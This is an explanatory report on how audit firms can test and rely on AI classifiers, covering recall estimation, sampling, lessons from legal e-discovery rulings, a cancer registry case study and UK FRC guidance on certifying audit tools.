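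Explanations can also help and harm the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people in 2025 to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from a model. About half also saw SHAP explanations. These made the model seem more transparent, and people who found it transparent were less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, other things being equal. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following wrong advice. On balance, people who found the model more transparent followed wrong advice more often. The researchers measured these attitudes instead of assigning them, so we can't be sure they caused the mistakes.

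The strongest argument for explanations is that they help people who have information the model lacks. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that people playing lenders undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and improved their accuracy. Auditors often have such information. If an explanation shows that a payment was flagged because the supplier is new, an auditor who visited the supplier last week can weigh that reason against what they saw.

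None of these participants were auditors at work. *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) describes a planned experiment closer to auditing, which will vary a fraud model's accuracy and whether its output comes with an explanation. Because the experiment will measure trust, it may not show whether people rely on the model appropriately.

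### Is testing enough?

Some practitioners think users don't need explanations if they test a tool well. Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups and small companies, and several believed examining enough inputs and outputs would show them how a model behaves. At one shopping company, a model meant to attract clicks began recommending blurry pictures, and the company responded with stricter testing. Explanations had disappointed the companies that tried them. One found LIME unhelpful for its users, and another's customers didn't know how to interpret the values that SHAP is based on.

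Auditors already use other instruments without seeing inside them. At a grain merchant, an auditor may rely on a weighbridge without understanding its electronics, as long as it gives the right reading for known weights. Those readings are better evidence that the weighbridge is accurate than an explanation of its electronics would be.

But a classifier is harder to test than a weighbridge. A weighbridge that is right at 10 tonnes and at 20 tonnes is very probably right at 15. A classifier can be right about large and small invoices but fail on invoices in a foreign currency, and a tester who never thinks of foreign currency won't find out. People can also be too confident in their tests. One healthcare start-up believed it was safe from blind spots because its training and test images came from the same devices, but such a test doesn't show whether the classifier works on images from a different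 device.

Peter Reilly, a consultant on corporate reporting, argued in a 2025 column for an accountancy magazine that a second auditor must be able to understand and replicate the first one's steps. He hoped that no regulator would accept an answer that nobody could explain. Many classifiers stay fixed between updates, although Reilly describes machine learning as software that evolves over time. If the firm keeps the data, the settings and the version of the tool, another auditor can usually reproduce the flags. This meets only half of Reilly's demand, since the second auditor may reproduce the flags without understanding them.

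Which side is right depends on what the auditor is trying to justify. If the tool flags an invoice and she finds the goods never arrived, the missing delivery justifies her conclusion. She doesn't need to know why the tool flagged it, although knowing the reason might have helped her decide where to look, as it did with the retailer's misdescribed journals. To justify leaving 98,955 entries unchecked, she needs evidence of the tool's recall on comparable entries; explanations of the flags can't justify that.

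Reilly's argument is strongest when the tool's answer is the conclusion. If a language model classifies a contract as containing no lease and nobody reads the contract, the auditor has no reason of her own for that conclusion. She needs to be able to point to the contract's terms, and a SHAP value for the word "rent" is not a substitute for them.

Giving people explanations doesn't necessarily help them give better reasons. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied people who had to justify their reports of illegal online content. Their written reasons were no better with conventional AI explanations than when they worked unaided, and were sometimes worse. An auditor who pastes the tool's explanation into the file may satisfy a reviewer without having thought about the entry.

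A firm can sometimes avoid the dispute by choosing a model that people can read directly. One of the two tools in the income study used a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. The model was 90.7% accurate, against 90.4% for the black-box model, and people read its charts more accurately. Kaur and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who opposes using after-the-fact explanations for high-stakes decisions because they may misrepresent the model. A simple model might do worse on fraud, where the warning sign may be an unusual combination of inputs, but a firm can test that before paying for a more complicated one.

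### What training covers, and whether it works

Accountants started with little knowledge of machine learning and related fields. ACCA's *Machine learning* (2019) reports a survey of 1,897 members and affiliates of ACCA, a global accountancy body, about terms such as "machine learning" and "data analytics". On average across these terms, 62% had at most a basic understanding and 13% had a high or expert one. ACCA said at the time that its courses emphasised an appreciation of technologies from analytics to AI. These figures are old, and many more accountants have used AI since.

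Other training, such as the ICAEW guide to clustering, teaches auditors to operate software. An auditor can appreciate the technology and operate the software but still be unable to tell whether the 90% a vendor reports is precision or recall.

The evidence that training helps people judge when to rely on a classifier is limited and indirect. The data scientists in the income study had a tutorial and still misread the charts. The healthcare start-up teaches its customers that a confidence score of 100% does not mean certainty, but Hopkins and Booth doubt that this is enough to prevent misplaced confidence. They recommend repeating the training as people gain experience and whenever the tool changes. Neither study compared trained users with untrained ones.

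A more promising exercise would give auditors the feedback they lack at work. Trainees could use a tool on journals with known errors, estimate its recall, and then see every error it missed. In the speed-dating experiments, people paid less attention to an advertised accuracy figure once they had seen the model's real score, which gives some reason to expect the exercise to help.

A firm could test this by giving the course to a random half of its auditors, then giving all of them two tools, one with a recall of 95% and one with a recall of 50%, along with the test results for each. If the course works, the trained auditors will check more of the entries the weaker tool left unflagged than the untrained ones do, but no more of those the stronger tool left unflagged. If they check more of both, the course has made them more suspicious but no better at telling a good tool from a bad one.

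## What tests should a tool pass before auditors rely on it?

To test a classifier, an audit firm mainly needs items whose correct answers it already knows, and it needs to decide in advance what result would be good enough.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

The firm should first write down what the tool has to find and what auditors will do with its output. "Flag entries that record revenue without a sale, so that the team can skip the rest" is specific enough to test, while "Find risky journals" is too vague. Misses matter most in the first example because nobody will look at the unflagged entries. If the team will go on sampling those entries as before, a miss does less harm and the firm can accept lower recall.

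The pass marks then depend on the consequences of each type of error. If the audit team has 60 hours to follow up flags and each takes three minutes, it can check at most 1,200, so the 1,045 flags in the 100,000-entry example would be acceptable. The firm might require recall of at least 80%, after working out how much misstatement its other tests could catch.

The firm should set these marks before seeing any results, since people who have already paid for a tool can usually find a reason to accept 72%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give lawyers the same advice in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* and say that one page may be enough for a simple case. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software.

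### Labelling a sample

The test items should come from the firm's own clients, because a tool that works on the vendor's examples may not work on the clients' items. Two people should label each item separately, without seeing the tool's output, and a third should settle disagreements. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) says that estimates of recall are valid only if they rest on independent judgements, and that lawyers seldom meet this condition.

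Small labelling mistakes can badly distort test results when bad entries are rare. Suppose someone labels 100,000 journal entries and correctly identifies the 50 bad ones, but also marks one good entry in 1,000 as bad. The labels then show about 150 bad entries, of which about 100 are actually good. If the tool flags 45 of the truly bad entries and perhaps one of the mislabelled ones, its measured recall is 31% instead of 90%. A second labeller should therefore take particular care over every entry that the first labelled bad.

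Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that after this blind round the labellers recheck each item where they and the tool disagree, and log every label they change. This second look catches real mistakes, but it can also reintroduce automation bias. If nearly all the logged changes match the tool's output, the firm should report the blind result as well.

The test items should also come from a later period than the training data. For example, auditors could test a tool trained on journal entries up to 2024 on entries from 2025, in the same mix as the clients posted them. All the entries from one fraud should be in either the training data or the test data, not both, so that information doesn't leak between them.

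### The cancer registry's second test

*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes how a classifier passed its first test but failed in routine use at British Columbia's cancer registry. Each year, a rule-based program there picks out about 127,000 pathology reports that seem to describe a tumour the registry must record. About 38,000 of these are false alarms. Experts had to read all 127,000 reports to find them, and the registry wanted a language model to do the sorting.

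The developers took 40,000 of these reports from 2021, trained the model on most of them and kept 20% for testing. On the test reports, the model had a recall of 98% and a specificity of 90%, which met the registry's standard.

They then compared it with experts on a random sample of reports from the live system. The experts had one minute for each report and did not know how any software had classified it. Borrowing from drug trials, the researchers called this an equivalence trial, in which the model passes only if the results show that it performs within a set margin of the experts. They chose a margin of two percentage points and calculated the number of reports they needed:

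*N* = 2 × ((*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>) / *δ*)² × *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *δ* is the margin, 0.02, and *p* is the experts' expected accuracy, 0.98. Both *z* values are 1.96. One limits the risk of passing a model that is worse than the margin allows, and the other gives a model as good as the experts a 97.5% chance of passing. The answer is 1,506 reports.

The model failed badly, with 85% recall and 70% specificity. About 89,000 of the 127,000 reports describe tumours that belong in the registry. At 85% recall, the model would miss about 13,000 of those reports a year, compared with about 1,800 expected from the first test.

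The first test had missed the problem because its reports came from the same batch of 40,000 that the developers had used to build the model. They had deliberately included many rare kinds of non-reportable tumour in that batch, and had also tuned the model's thresholds to it. They then retrained a simpler model on 40,000 reports chosen at random. It reached 98% recall and 92% specificity on 30,400 reports from 2021 to 2023, and it passed a second trial.

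Gondara and colleagues don't give separate figures for the second trial and say only that the results mirrored those on the test reports. A specificity of 92% is hard to reconcile with a two-point margin, unless the margin applied only to reportable tumours or the experts made similar mistakes. The trial also sampled only reports that the rule-based program had picked out, so any tumours the rules missed reached neither the model nor the experts. An audit firm would create the same blind spot if it tested a new classifier only on entries that its old rules had flagged.

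### How little a small test proves

A firm will probably have fewer labelled items than the registry. Suppose it has 20 bad entries and the tool flags 18. The measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The tool would flag 18 or more of the 20 in about one test in 40 if its true recall were 68%, and 18 or fewer about as rarely if it were 99%.

| Bad items in the test | Flagged | Measured recall | 95% interval |
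|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 400 | 360 | 90% | 87% to 93% |

Testing four times as many items makes the interval only about half as wide. The intervals also assume that the items are independent. Twenty copies of one faulty rent payment provide little more information than one item, because the tool will probably flag all of them or none.

The firm should compare its pass mark with the lower end of the confidence interval for recall. Even if the tool flags all 20 bad entries in a test, the lower end is only 83%, so the test is too small for a firm that wants to be confident of 85% recall.

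Some good tools will also fail a strict pass mark. To keep the lower end of the confidence interval for recall above 80%, a tool has to flag at least 89 of 100 bad entries, and a tool with a true recall of 90% will fall short of that in about 30% of tests. A firm that finds this too wasteful can use more test items or accept a lower pass mark, as long as it decides before the test.

A test should be judged by how many bad items it contains, so one with 5,000 entries can still be small. Lawyers often quote 385 documents as enough to measure recall to within five percentage points. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that this means 385 relevant documents, so the full sample must be large enough to include them. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation, Part II* gives an example in which 3% of documents are relevant and the search finds 89% of them. Measuring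 that recall to within five points takes about 150 relevant documents, which requires a sample of about 5,000. Bad journal entries are so much rarer that finding 150 at random would take about 300,000 entries.

### Checking the entries that nobody flagged

A tool can miss most bad entries even if an auditor finds no errors in a sample of the entries it left unflagged. Suppose she draws 300 of the 98,955 unflagged entries at random and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the sample size. Here that is 1%, or nearly 1,000 missed entries. If the tool had found 45 bad entries and missed 1,000, its recall would be about 4%.

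The tool in the example missed only 5 bad entries. To show with 95% confidence that it had missed no more than 5, the auditor would have to check about 39,000 unflagged entries without finding a bad one. At three minutes each, that would take nearly 2,000 hours.

A stratified sample makes better use of the auditor's time. She divides the unflagged entries into groups and checks more entries in the groups where a miss is more likely or would do more harm. If 200 of the entries are above £100,000, she can check all of them in 10 hours. Any bad entry she hasn't found must then be £100,000 or less, which helps her judge whether the accounts contain a material misstatement.

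She can also group entries by the tool's scores. Suppose 2,000 entries scored just below the threshold, and 4 of the 5 missed entries are among them. Checking all 2,000 would find those 4, whereas 2,000 entries drawn at random from the whole unflagged pile would contain an average of 0.1 missed entries. If she checks only 500 of the 2,000 and finds one missed entry, she has to count it as four when estimating the total. She also needs to sample the low-scoring entries, in case the tool gave a fraudulent entry a very low score.

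Stratified sampling can give a worse estimate of a tool's accuracy than plain random sampling if the checks are divided badly among the groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) estimated a language model's accuracy on a large multiple-choice exam by checking 200 answers, grouped by the model's reported confidence. The estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when the same number was checked from each group, and by 2.5 when more were checked from the larger groups. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8. About a fifth of the answers on this exam were wrong, but when errors are very rare and cluster in a small group, it makes sense to check a larger share of that group.

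### How lawyers check what a search has missed

Lawyers have worked on the same problem for years, with opponents who have a strong incentive to find mistakes. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests. When there are too many to read, lawyers use a classifier to find the relevant ones and discard the rest. They call the share of discarded documents that are relevant "elusion".

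The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), ordered a test that samples three groups of documents. A lawyer who knows the case judges 3,000 of them, mixed together, without knowing which group each came from. The sample sizes below are the court's, and the other numbers are invented:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in the group |
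|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found relevant | 60,000 | 500 | 450 | 54,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 40,000 | 500 | 25 | 2,000 |
| Excluded by the software | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 9,000 |

The search found about 54,000 of 65,000 relevant documents, a recall of 83%. The third group is so large that small changes in its sample would change this estimate considerably. Finding 20 relevant documents in a sample of 2,000 is consistent with about 5,500 to 13,900 in the whole group, and that uncertainty alone means recall could be anywhere from 77% to 88%.

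ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that lawyers who sample only the discarded documents can overestimate recall. In its example, they would calculate recall as 87% because they would assume that all 60,000 documents in the first group were relevant and overlook the 2,000 that a person wrongly rejected.

A tool with low elusion can also have poor recall. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, 2% of them relevant. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 10 relevant ones, so elusion is only 0.67%, but recall is about 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%.

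### What courts have accepted

Under the Illinois order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the parties also have to look at what the search missed. If many of the missed documents are important and differ from those already found, the review continues and the parties may have to repeat the test. The order in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020) uses the same range. It calls for a sample of the discarded documents large enough to estimate recall to within three percentage points, up to a limit of 2,500 documents. Both orders apply even to reviews done entirely by hand.

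The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), a guide to rulings on technology-assisted review, describes other cases that fit this pattern. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, a first search reached 68.5% recall and a longer one about 85%, which the court called reasonable. The work had cost $600,000, and the court refused to order more. In the *Diisocyanates* case, a court-appointed expert accepted recall of 74% to 89%, partly because the missed documents resembled ones the searches had found. Some defendants still had to keep reviewing documents, because 15% or 19% of the last ones they had reviewed were relevant.

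The same expert had earlier rejected a plan to measure recall for the classifier alone, because keyword searches had removed documents before the classifier ran. In 2024 the judge in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* ordered the parties to disclose "end-to-end recall", which counts those losses too, as the law firm Sidley explains. Auditors need the same figure. If a filter for small amounts removes 10 of 50 bad entries and the classifier flags 36 of the other 40, the classifier's recall is 90% but the whole procedure's is 72%.

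Courts have begun to apply these ideas to generative AI. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in mid-2026, an AI tool made the final decision on each document and people checked samples of its work. The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, but the court refused because they had not identified a specific fault in the documents they received (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*). Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) stress in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that the judge held the tool to the same standard as older software. But the judge didn't find that the tool was accurate, and the plaintiffs hadn't objected to its use. Days later, in a dispute between the Federal Trade Commission and Uber, another judge in the same district ordered disclosure of a random sample of training documents that reviewers had marked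 irrelevant.

An audit firm can copy the lawyers' sampling method, but it should be wary of their passing thresholds. Emails about one event tend to repeat each other, so a lawyer who misses one may find the same facts in another, but an auditor who misses a fraudulent entry may not get another chance to detect the fraud. An auditor also can't wait for a specific sign that something is missing, because a manager who commits fraud tries to hide such signs.

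A limit on elusion would be useless for rare errors. In *James v. Cerebras*, the parties agreed that elusion should not exceed 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). In the journal example, a tool that flagged nothing would meet that limit, with an elusion of 0.05%.

### Planting errors

Most firms will also have to plant some bad entries. They should do this in a copy of a past journal to keep false entries out of the real books. The people who plant the errors should know fraud and bookkeeping but not how the tool works. Real errors from old audits are good examples to copy.

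The firm should report recall separately for each kind of error. Suppose it plants 20 errors of each of five kinds: duplicated invoices, entries in the wrong period, payments to invented suppliers, wrong descriptions, and false revenue spread over many small entries. The tool flags all 80 errors of the first four kinds but only 10 of the 20 false revenue entries. Its overall recall is 90%, yet it misses half of the false revenue entries, which would worry an auditor most. Twenty entries are too few to measure recall for false revenue precisely (the 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 73%), but they are enough to show a serious weakness.

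To test an anomaly detection tool, the firm should plant only a few errors in each of several copies of the journal. A hundred similar false entries in one small journal may no longer look unusual, so the tool could miss errors it would catch in practice.

Planted errors also inflate precision, because they raise the base rate. In the 100,000 entries, the tool usually flags 45 real errors and raises 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 4%. If it also flags 90 of 100 planted errors, its precision appears to be 12%. The firm should leave the planted entries out when it calculates precision.

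### Comparing the tool with the old procedure

The firm should run its existing rules on the same labelled entries, with both methods flagging about the same number, and compare which bad entries each finds. Suppose the rules find 35 of the 50 bad entries and the tool finds 45, with 33 in common. The tool finds 12 that the rules miss, and the rules find 2 that the tool misses. If the two methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the tool is probably better. But using both would find 47 bad entries, 2 more than the tool alone.

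The firm should also break down the results by type of client. If a tool flags 70 of 72 bad entries at manufacturers but only 20 of 28 at banks, its overall recall is again 90%, but the firm has good reason not to use it at banks yet. The firm will rarely have enough bad entries to measure recall well for every type of client. If it has none for a given type, it should record the tool as untested there, and teams should keep their old procedure for those clients.

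Next, the firm should run the tool beside the old procedure on live audits for a year. The team should finish its usual work before it sees the flags, and it shouldn't reduce testing because of the tool. A year is unlikely to turn up enough bad entries to measure recall, but it can reveal problems that don't show up in a prepared test file, such as a client whose system exports dates in another format, or a surge of flags at year end, when nobody has time to check them.

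### Testing the auditor and the tool together

The tests so far cover only the software, but an auditor who misses a warning or wrongly clears a flag does the same damage as a software error. In the last test, auditors work through finished cases using the tool's output, some of which the firm has deliberately made wrong.

Suppose a firm has 30 auditors each read 40 old contracts, some of which contain a risky term. The firm shows each auditor the tool's correct classification for 36 contracts and a wrong one for the other four, with two risky contracts marked as safe and two safe ones marked as risky. It varies which contracts have the wrong classification, so that it can compare auditors who saw the right and wrong answers for the same contract. Another group reads the contracts without the tool, so that the firm can tell whether auditors missed a term because the tool misled them or because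 the term was hard to spot.

The firm can combine the results with the tool's recall. Suppose auditors find 70% of the risky contracts on their own, 85% when the tool correctly flags them, and 40% when it wrongly marks them as safe. With a tool that has 90% recall, they would find about 81% overall, which is more than they find alone. With a tool that has 60% recall, they would find 67%, and the firm would be better off without it. These figures assume that someone reads every contract. If auditors skip the unflagged ones, they will find none of the risky contracts the tool misses.

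The auditors should know that the tool makes mistakes, as they would in practice, but not how many the firm has added. If half of the outputs are wrong, they will soon notice and become more careful than they are at work. Each auditor sees only four wrong outputs, so the firm needs a fair number of auditors. One person's answers tend to be alike, so 120 answers from 30 people provide less information than 120 answers from different people. Afterwards the firm should show everyone the errors, which gives them some of the feedback they lack on live audits.

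### What to ask the vendor

All of these tests use only the tool's inputs and outputs, so the firm can run them without access to the model. Some checks don't need labels either. The firm can run the same file twice, shuffle the rows, or change the reference numbers, and the flags should stay the same unless order or numbering is meant to matter. These checks are especially worth doing with a language model, which may classify the same contract differently on different runs.

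Other facts have to come from the vendor. The protocol in *James v. Cerebras* is a useful pattern, because it makes each side disclose which AI model and version it uses, which documents the AI can't process, and the instructions it gives the AI. eDiscovery Today was surprised that the parties agreed to share those instructions, and a vendor may refuse to. An audit firm might ask:

- Which version is this, and how much notice will we get before you change the model, its instructions or the threshold?
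- Which items does the tool skip, such as scanned pages, foreign currencies or very long contracts?
- At the threshold we will use, how many good and bad items did it flag and leave unflagged, for each type of client?
- Who labelled the test items, and had they seen the tool's output?
- How many versions did you try on those items before choosing this one?

The third question is about counts because reported percentages can be wrong. In an airline-fare case described by The Sedona Conference, a defendant reported that its document search had a recall of 85% and a precision of 58%. The plaintiffs recalculated the figures from the sample and got 97.4% and 16.7%. The defendant admitted the mistake, but by then the plaintiffs had received far more irrelevant documents than they expected, and their 70 lawyers could not finish the review by the deadline.

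If the vendor won't answer, the firm can still run its own tests, but it should not use the vendor's figures as a reason to run smaller ones.

### When to stop and when to test again

However good a tool's averages look, a firm should not use it if the lower end of its recall interval is below the pass mark, or if it almost never flags some kind of material error that no other procedure reliably covers. The firm should also not use the tool if it skips entries without warning, if its flags change between identical runs and nobody can explain why, or if auditors do worse with it than without it. If anyone discovers that test items were in the training data, the firm has to discard the results and test again with new items.

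If the tool fails, the developer can repair it and test it again, as the cancer registry's developer did. The second test needs fresh items too. A developer who has studied the 10 entries the tool missed can easily make it flag those 10, but it may still miss others like them.

A pass applies to one version of the tool, used in one way on one kind of data. The firm should test again when the vendor changes the model, when anyone changes the threshold or the instructions, when auditors start to use the tool for a new purpose, or when the client goes through a big change such as a takeover. In *James v. Cerebras*, each side has three business days to disclose a change to its instructions, with the edits marked. A firm could put a similar term in its contract with the vendor, preferably requiring notice before the change takes effect.

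Rerunning the old labelled file is a quick first check on a new version of the tool. If hundreds of flags change, the firm needs a full test. To check whether the tool still works after a change at the client, the firm has to label some new entries, because the old file contains only data from before the change.

The number of flags can give an early warning. The tool in the journal example raises about 87 a month, and random variation would usually leave the total between about 70 and 105. A month with 150 flags, or with 30, needs an explanation, but the auditor should first compare it with the same month last year, since journals often have more entries at year end. A steady number is only mildly reassuring, because a tool can keep raising the same number of flags while finding fewer bad entries.

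### Can a small firm afford this?

A firm with ten staff might reasonably object that it can't label thousands of entries or spare 30 auditors, although a sample with 20 bad entries provides no more evidence at a small firm than at a large one. Courts have some sympathy with objections about burden. The Illinois order lets a party ask for smaller samples if the usual ones would be too burdensome. In a case against the city of Los Angeles, the judge ruled that the plaintiff would have to pay half the cost of a quality check if it insisted on one.

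Some of the tests are less work than they sound. Experts read the cancer registry's 1,506 reports at one minute each, or about 25 hours in all. Gondara and colleagues now spread the work over a year, with the experts reading about 126 reports a month in roughly two hours. They can see signs of trouble within months and get the full statistical result at the end of the year. For a test that uses planted errors, two people could probably plant 100 in a copy of an old journal in a couple of days.

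Small firms that use the same product can also share the testing. If four firms each test it on 25 real bad entries, they have 100 between them. They need to exchange only the counts, so no client's data has to leave the firm that holds it. The combined figure is useful only if the firms' clients are similar.

Having a second AI model label the items is a less promising way to save money. Choi and colleagues had eight language models judge each other's exam answers, which gave 56 pairs of models. Using an AI judge first requires measuring its mistakes, which takes human labels. Even on favourable assumptions, only 6 of the 56 pairs would have needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers by hand. On a second exam, which included images, no pair would have saved any human labels.

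A small firm can also rely on the tool less. If it keeps its usual sample and checks the tool's flags as extra items, the audit is no worse off when the tool misses an entry, and the firm loses only the time spent on false alarms. It then needs to know only whether the flags are worth that time, which it will learn by following them up. It needs the larger tests before it treats the lack of a flag as a reason to reduce its other work.

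## What do regulators require, and what do audit firms do?

Regulators in the UK and the US require audit firms to gather enough evidence, but largely let each firm decide how many errors a tool may make. So whether a classifier is tested thoroughly before auditors rely on it depends mostly on the firm.

### Rules and guidance in the UK

The binding rules in the UK are the auditing standards, or ISAs (UK), and the quality-management standards, or ISQMs (UK). ISQM (UK) 1 gives firms two duties that apply to AI but are not specific to it. A firm must set itself the objective of obtaining or developing suitable technology and maintaining and using it properly, and it must document how it has addressed the risk of not meeting that objective.

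The FRC has published several guidance documents on how firms can meet these standards when they use AI. In its 2025 guidance on documentation, the FRC says it will assess firms only against the standards themselves. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025) nevertheless describes that guidance as regulatory expectations. A firm that ignores it breaks no rule, but may have to persuade an inspector that it met the standard in some other way.

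### How the six largest firms approve a tool

The most detailed evidence of what firms do comes from the FRC's review of how the six largest UK firms certify, or approve, their tools. The review covers BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. The FRC sent them questions in April 2024, met each firm that summer, compared their answers in the autumn, and published the results in June 2025.

The FRC based its review on the firms' answers, their written policies and a small sample of tools. The review therefore describes the firms' procedures in 2024 and gives no error rates for any tool. It also covers every kind of automated audit tool, many of which are not classifiers.

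A new tool typically goes through these steps:

1. Someone in the firm proposes it, and the firm prepares a business case.
2. The firm adopts a tool from its international network, builds one or buys one. Specialists in audit methods check that it fits the way the firm audits.
3. A central team tests it, and the tool's owner and others approve it. Often a few audit teams try it first.
4. The firm releases it with guidance or training, and usually certifies it again if it changes.

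All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with what they expected or by reviewing its code. Such a comparison works well for a tool that adds up invoices, because a single wrong total reveals a fault. A classifier will get some items wrong even when it works as designed, so the firm needs to know how many errors it makes and what kind. The FRC doesn't report whether any firm worked that out.

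The firms differed more on other points:

| Practice | Firms, out of six |
|---|---|
| Tested that tools work as intended before release | 6 |
| Recorded a tool's limitations in the certification template | 2 |
| Asked each tool's owner to confirm every year that nothing important had changed | 2 |
| Recertified every tool at least once every three years | 1 |
| Reported how much auditors used key tools against a target | 1 |
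| Formally measured the effect of tools on audit quality | 0 |

The other four firms said they told auditors about limitations through training and guidance where relevant. That may work for the main tools, but firms typically gave formal training only on global tools that they expected auditors to use on many audits. If a less common tool can't read invoices in foreign currencies, an auditor may learn this only by reading the guidance closely. If the certification template has a space for limitations, somebody at least has to think about them before the firm approves the tool.

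Several firms exempted tools from central certification if only a few teams used them, and left each team to assess the tools it used. Most firms gave those teams a form to complete, but the wording of some forms suggested they were optional. Some firms had never put certain older tools through the formal process because those tools were already in use when it began.

Most of the firms certified tools globally, through their international networks. Some UK firms did no further testing once their network had approved a tool, although they usually took part in the network's tests. A tool tested mostly on American clients could perform differently on British ones, for the same reasons that the sepsis model's results varied between hospitals.

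Pilot tests have a similar weakness. Some firms said they might try a tool on lower-risk audits before using it on listed companies, banks and insurers. This limits the harm if the tool fails, but lower-risk audits will probably contain fewer and simpler misstatements. A successful pilot then shows that the software runs and that staff can use it, but provides very little evidence about its recall on a complicated fraud.

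### AI arrived before the checks for it

In 2024, audit firms were starting to deploy machine-learning tools that search all journals or revenue transactions for unusual items. The firms acknowledged that their certification processes might not address the extra risks, and they planned to add AI-specific checks. The FRC urged them to add these checks as soon as possible because auditors were already using the tools.

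The FRC suggested that those checks might cover the model's origin and version, its training data, whether auditors can interpret its output, whether it is biased, and what extra training auditors need. These questions are useful, but a firm could answer all of them and still not know what share of bad entries the tool finds.

At the time of the review, firms used generative AI only for productivity aids such as chatbots. By September 2026, EY had introduced AI agents across its global audit operations (ICAEW, *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations*, 2026). The FRC planned to review generative AI at the eight largest UK firms later in 2026, according to DataSnipper, which sells audit software. Until the FRC publishes its findings, outsiders can't easily tell how far the firms' certification has caught up with these changes.

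### What firms monitor after release

Firms mainly monitored how many teams used their most popular tools, usually to manage software licences. The one firm with usage targets had the most developed measure, but such targets could make over-trust worse. A manager who has to show that 90% of teams ran the journal tool has a reason to discourage teams from rejecting it, even when it doesn't suit the client's data.

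None of the firms had a formal way to measure how tools affected audit quality. The FRC understood that the firms wanted to develop one, and encouraged them to.

A tool's effect is hard to measure from audit outcomes. Suppose serious misstatements later come to light in 5 of a firm's 1,000 audits in an average year, and a new tool would prevent 2 of them. The firm would then expect 3 a year. But chance alone would produce 3 or fewer in about a quarter of years without the tool, so one good year would be weak evidence that the tool works. The misstatements might also take years to emerge.

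Despite that difficulty, a firm can still measure a classifier's recall. High recall doesn't guarantee better audits, because auditors may ignore the flags, but without knowing the recall a firm can hardly judge whether the tool helps.

Firms mostly relied on a tool's owner to notice when it needed recertification, usually because the tool had changed. This would catch a new version of a classifier but could miss a change in its input data. The firm with a three-year limit would eventually recertify the classifier, but could use it in three annual audits first.

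### Records for the firm and for the audit file

Alongside the review, the FRC published its documentation guidance, which includes the example of the retailer's journals. It divides the records of an AI tool between the firm's central files and the file for each audit:

| Subject | Central records | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | What it does, its purpose and the kind of technology | A brief description and usually the version number |
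| Suitability | The conditions for using it, such as the data it needs | Why the team thought those conditions were met |
| Inputs | The data used to train or test it, and why the firm was allowed to use them | The data or prompts the team entered, and how it checked that the data were complete and accurate |
| Reliability | How the firm developed, tested and governs the tool | Approval for this audit, unless the tool is approved for all audits |
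| Output | Guidance on interpreting it and avoiding automation bias | How the team used it to reach a conclusion or plan more work |

The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more the FRC expects the firm's central records to contain. This saves each team from copying out the same description, and the FRC warns that excessive documentation takes time away from the audit. But it means an auditor can complete the file properly without seeing the tool's test results.

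If a firm trained the tool itself, its central records should include the criteria for measuring the tool's performance. The guidance doesn't specify a particular measure, such as recall, or a minimum result. The firm should also record why it is confident that the tool works, and a careful firm would include the tool's confusion matrix in that record.

The FRC accepts that a firm may not be able to get the full development history of a tool it buys. It still expects the firm to record how the tool meets auditing and ethical standards, how the firm made sure that any use of data to train or test the tool was permitted, which versions the vendor supports, and when the vendor will update them. If a tool changes continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it makes sure the tool remains suitable.

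If the vendor won't share the evidence that a tool works, the firm may rely on independent assurance instead, but what that assurance covers varies widely. A report on the security of the vendor's servers does not show how many risky contracts the classifier misses, and even a test of the classifier may have used contracts from a different industry.

### The 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI

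In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy). *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) presents it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance is written for the technical teams that build and approve tools, rather than for auditors at a client.

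The FRC divides the risks to an audit into three categories. The first is deficient output, such as a missed refund term or an invented contract clause. Errors can build up when a system works in stages. For example, a language model might extract a clause and then evaluate it, followed by a third step. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time.

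The second risk is misuse of sound output, for example when an auditor treats a tool's suggested risk rating as a conclusion instead of considering it when forming one. The third is a non-compliant methodology, where following the firm's instructions leads to an audit that fails to meet the standards, even though the tool works well.

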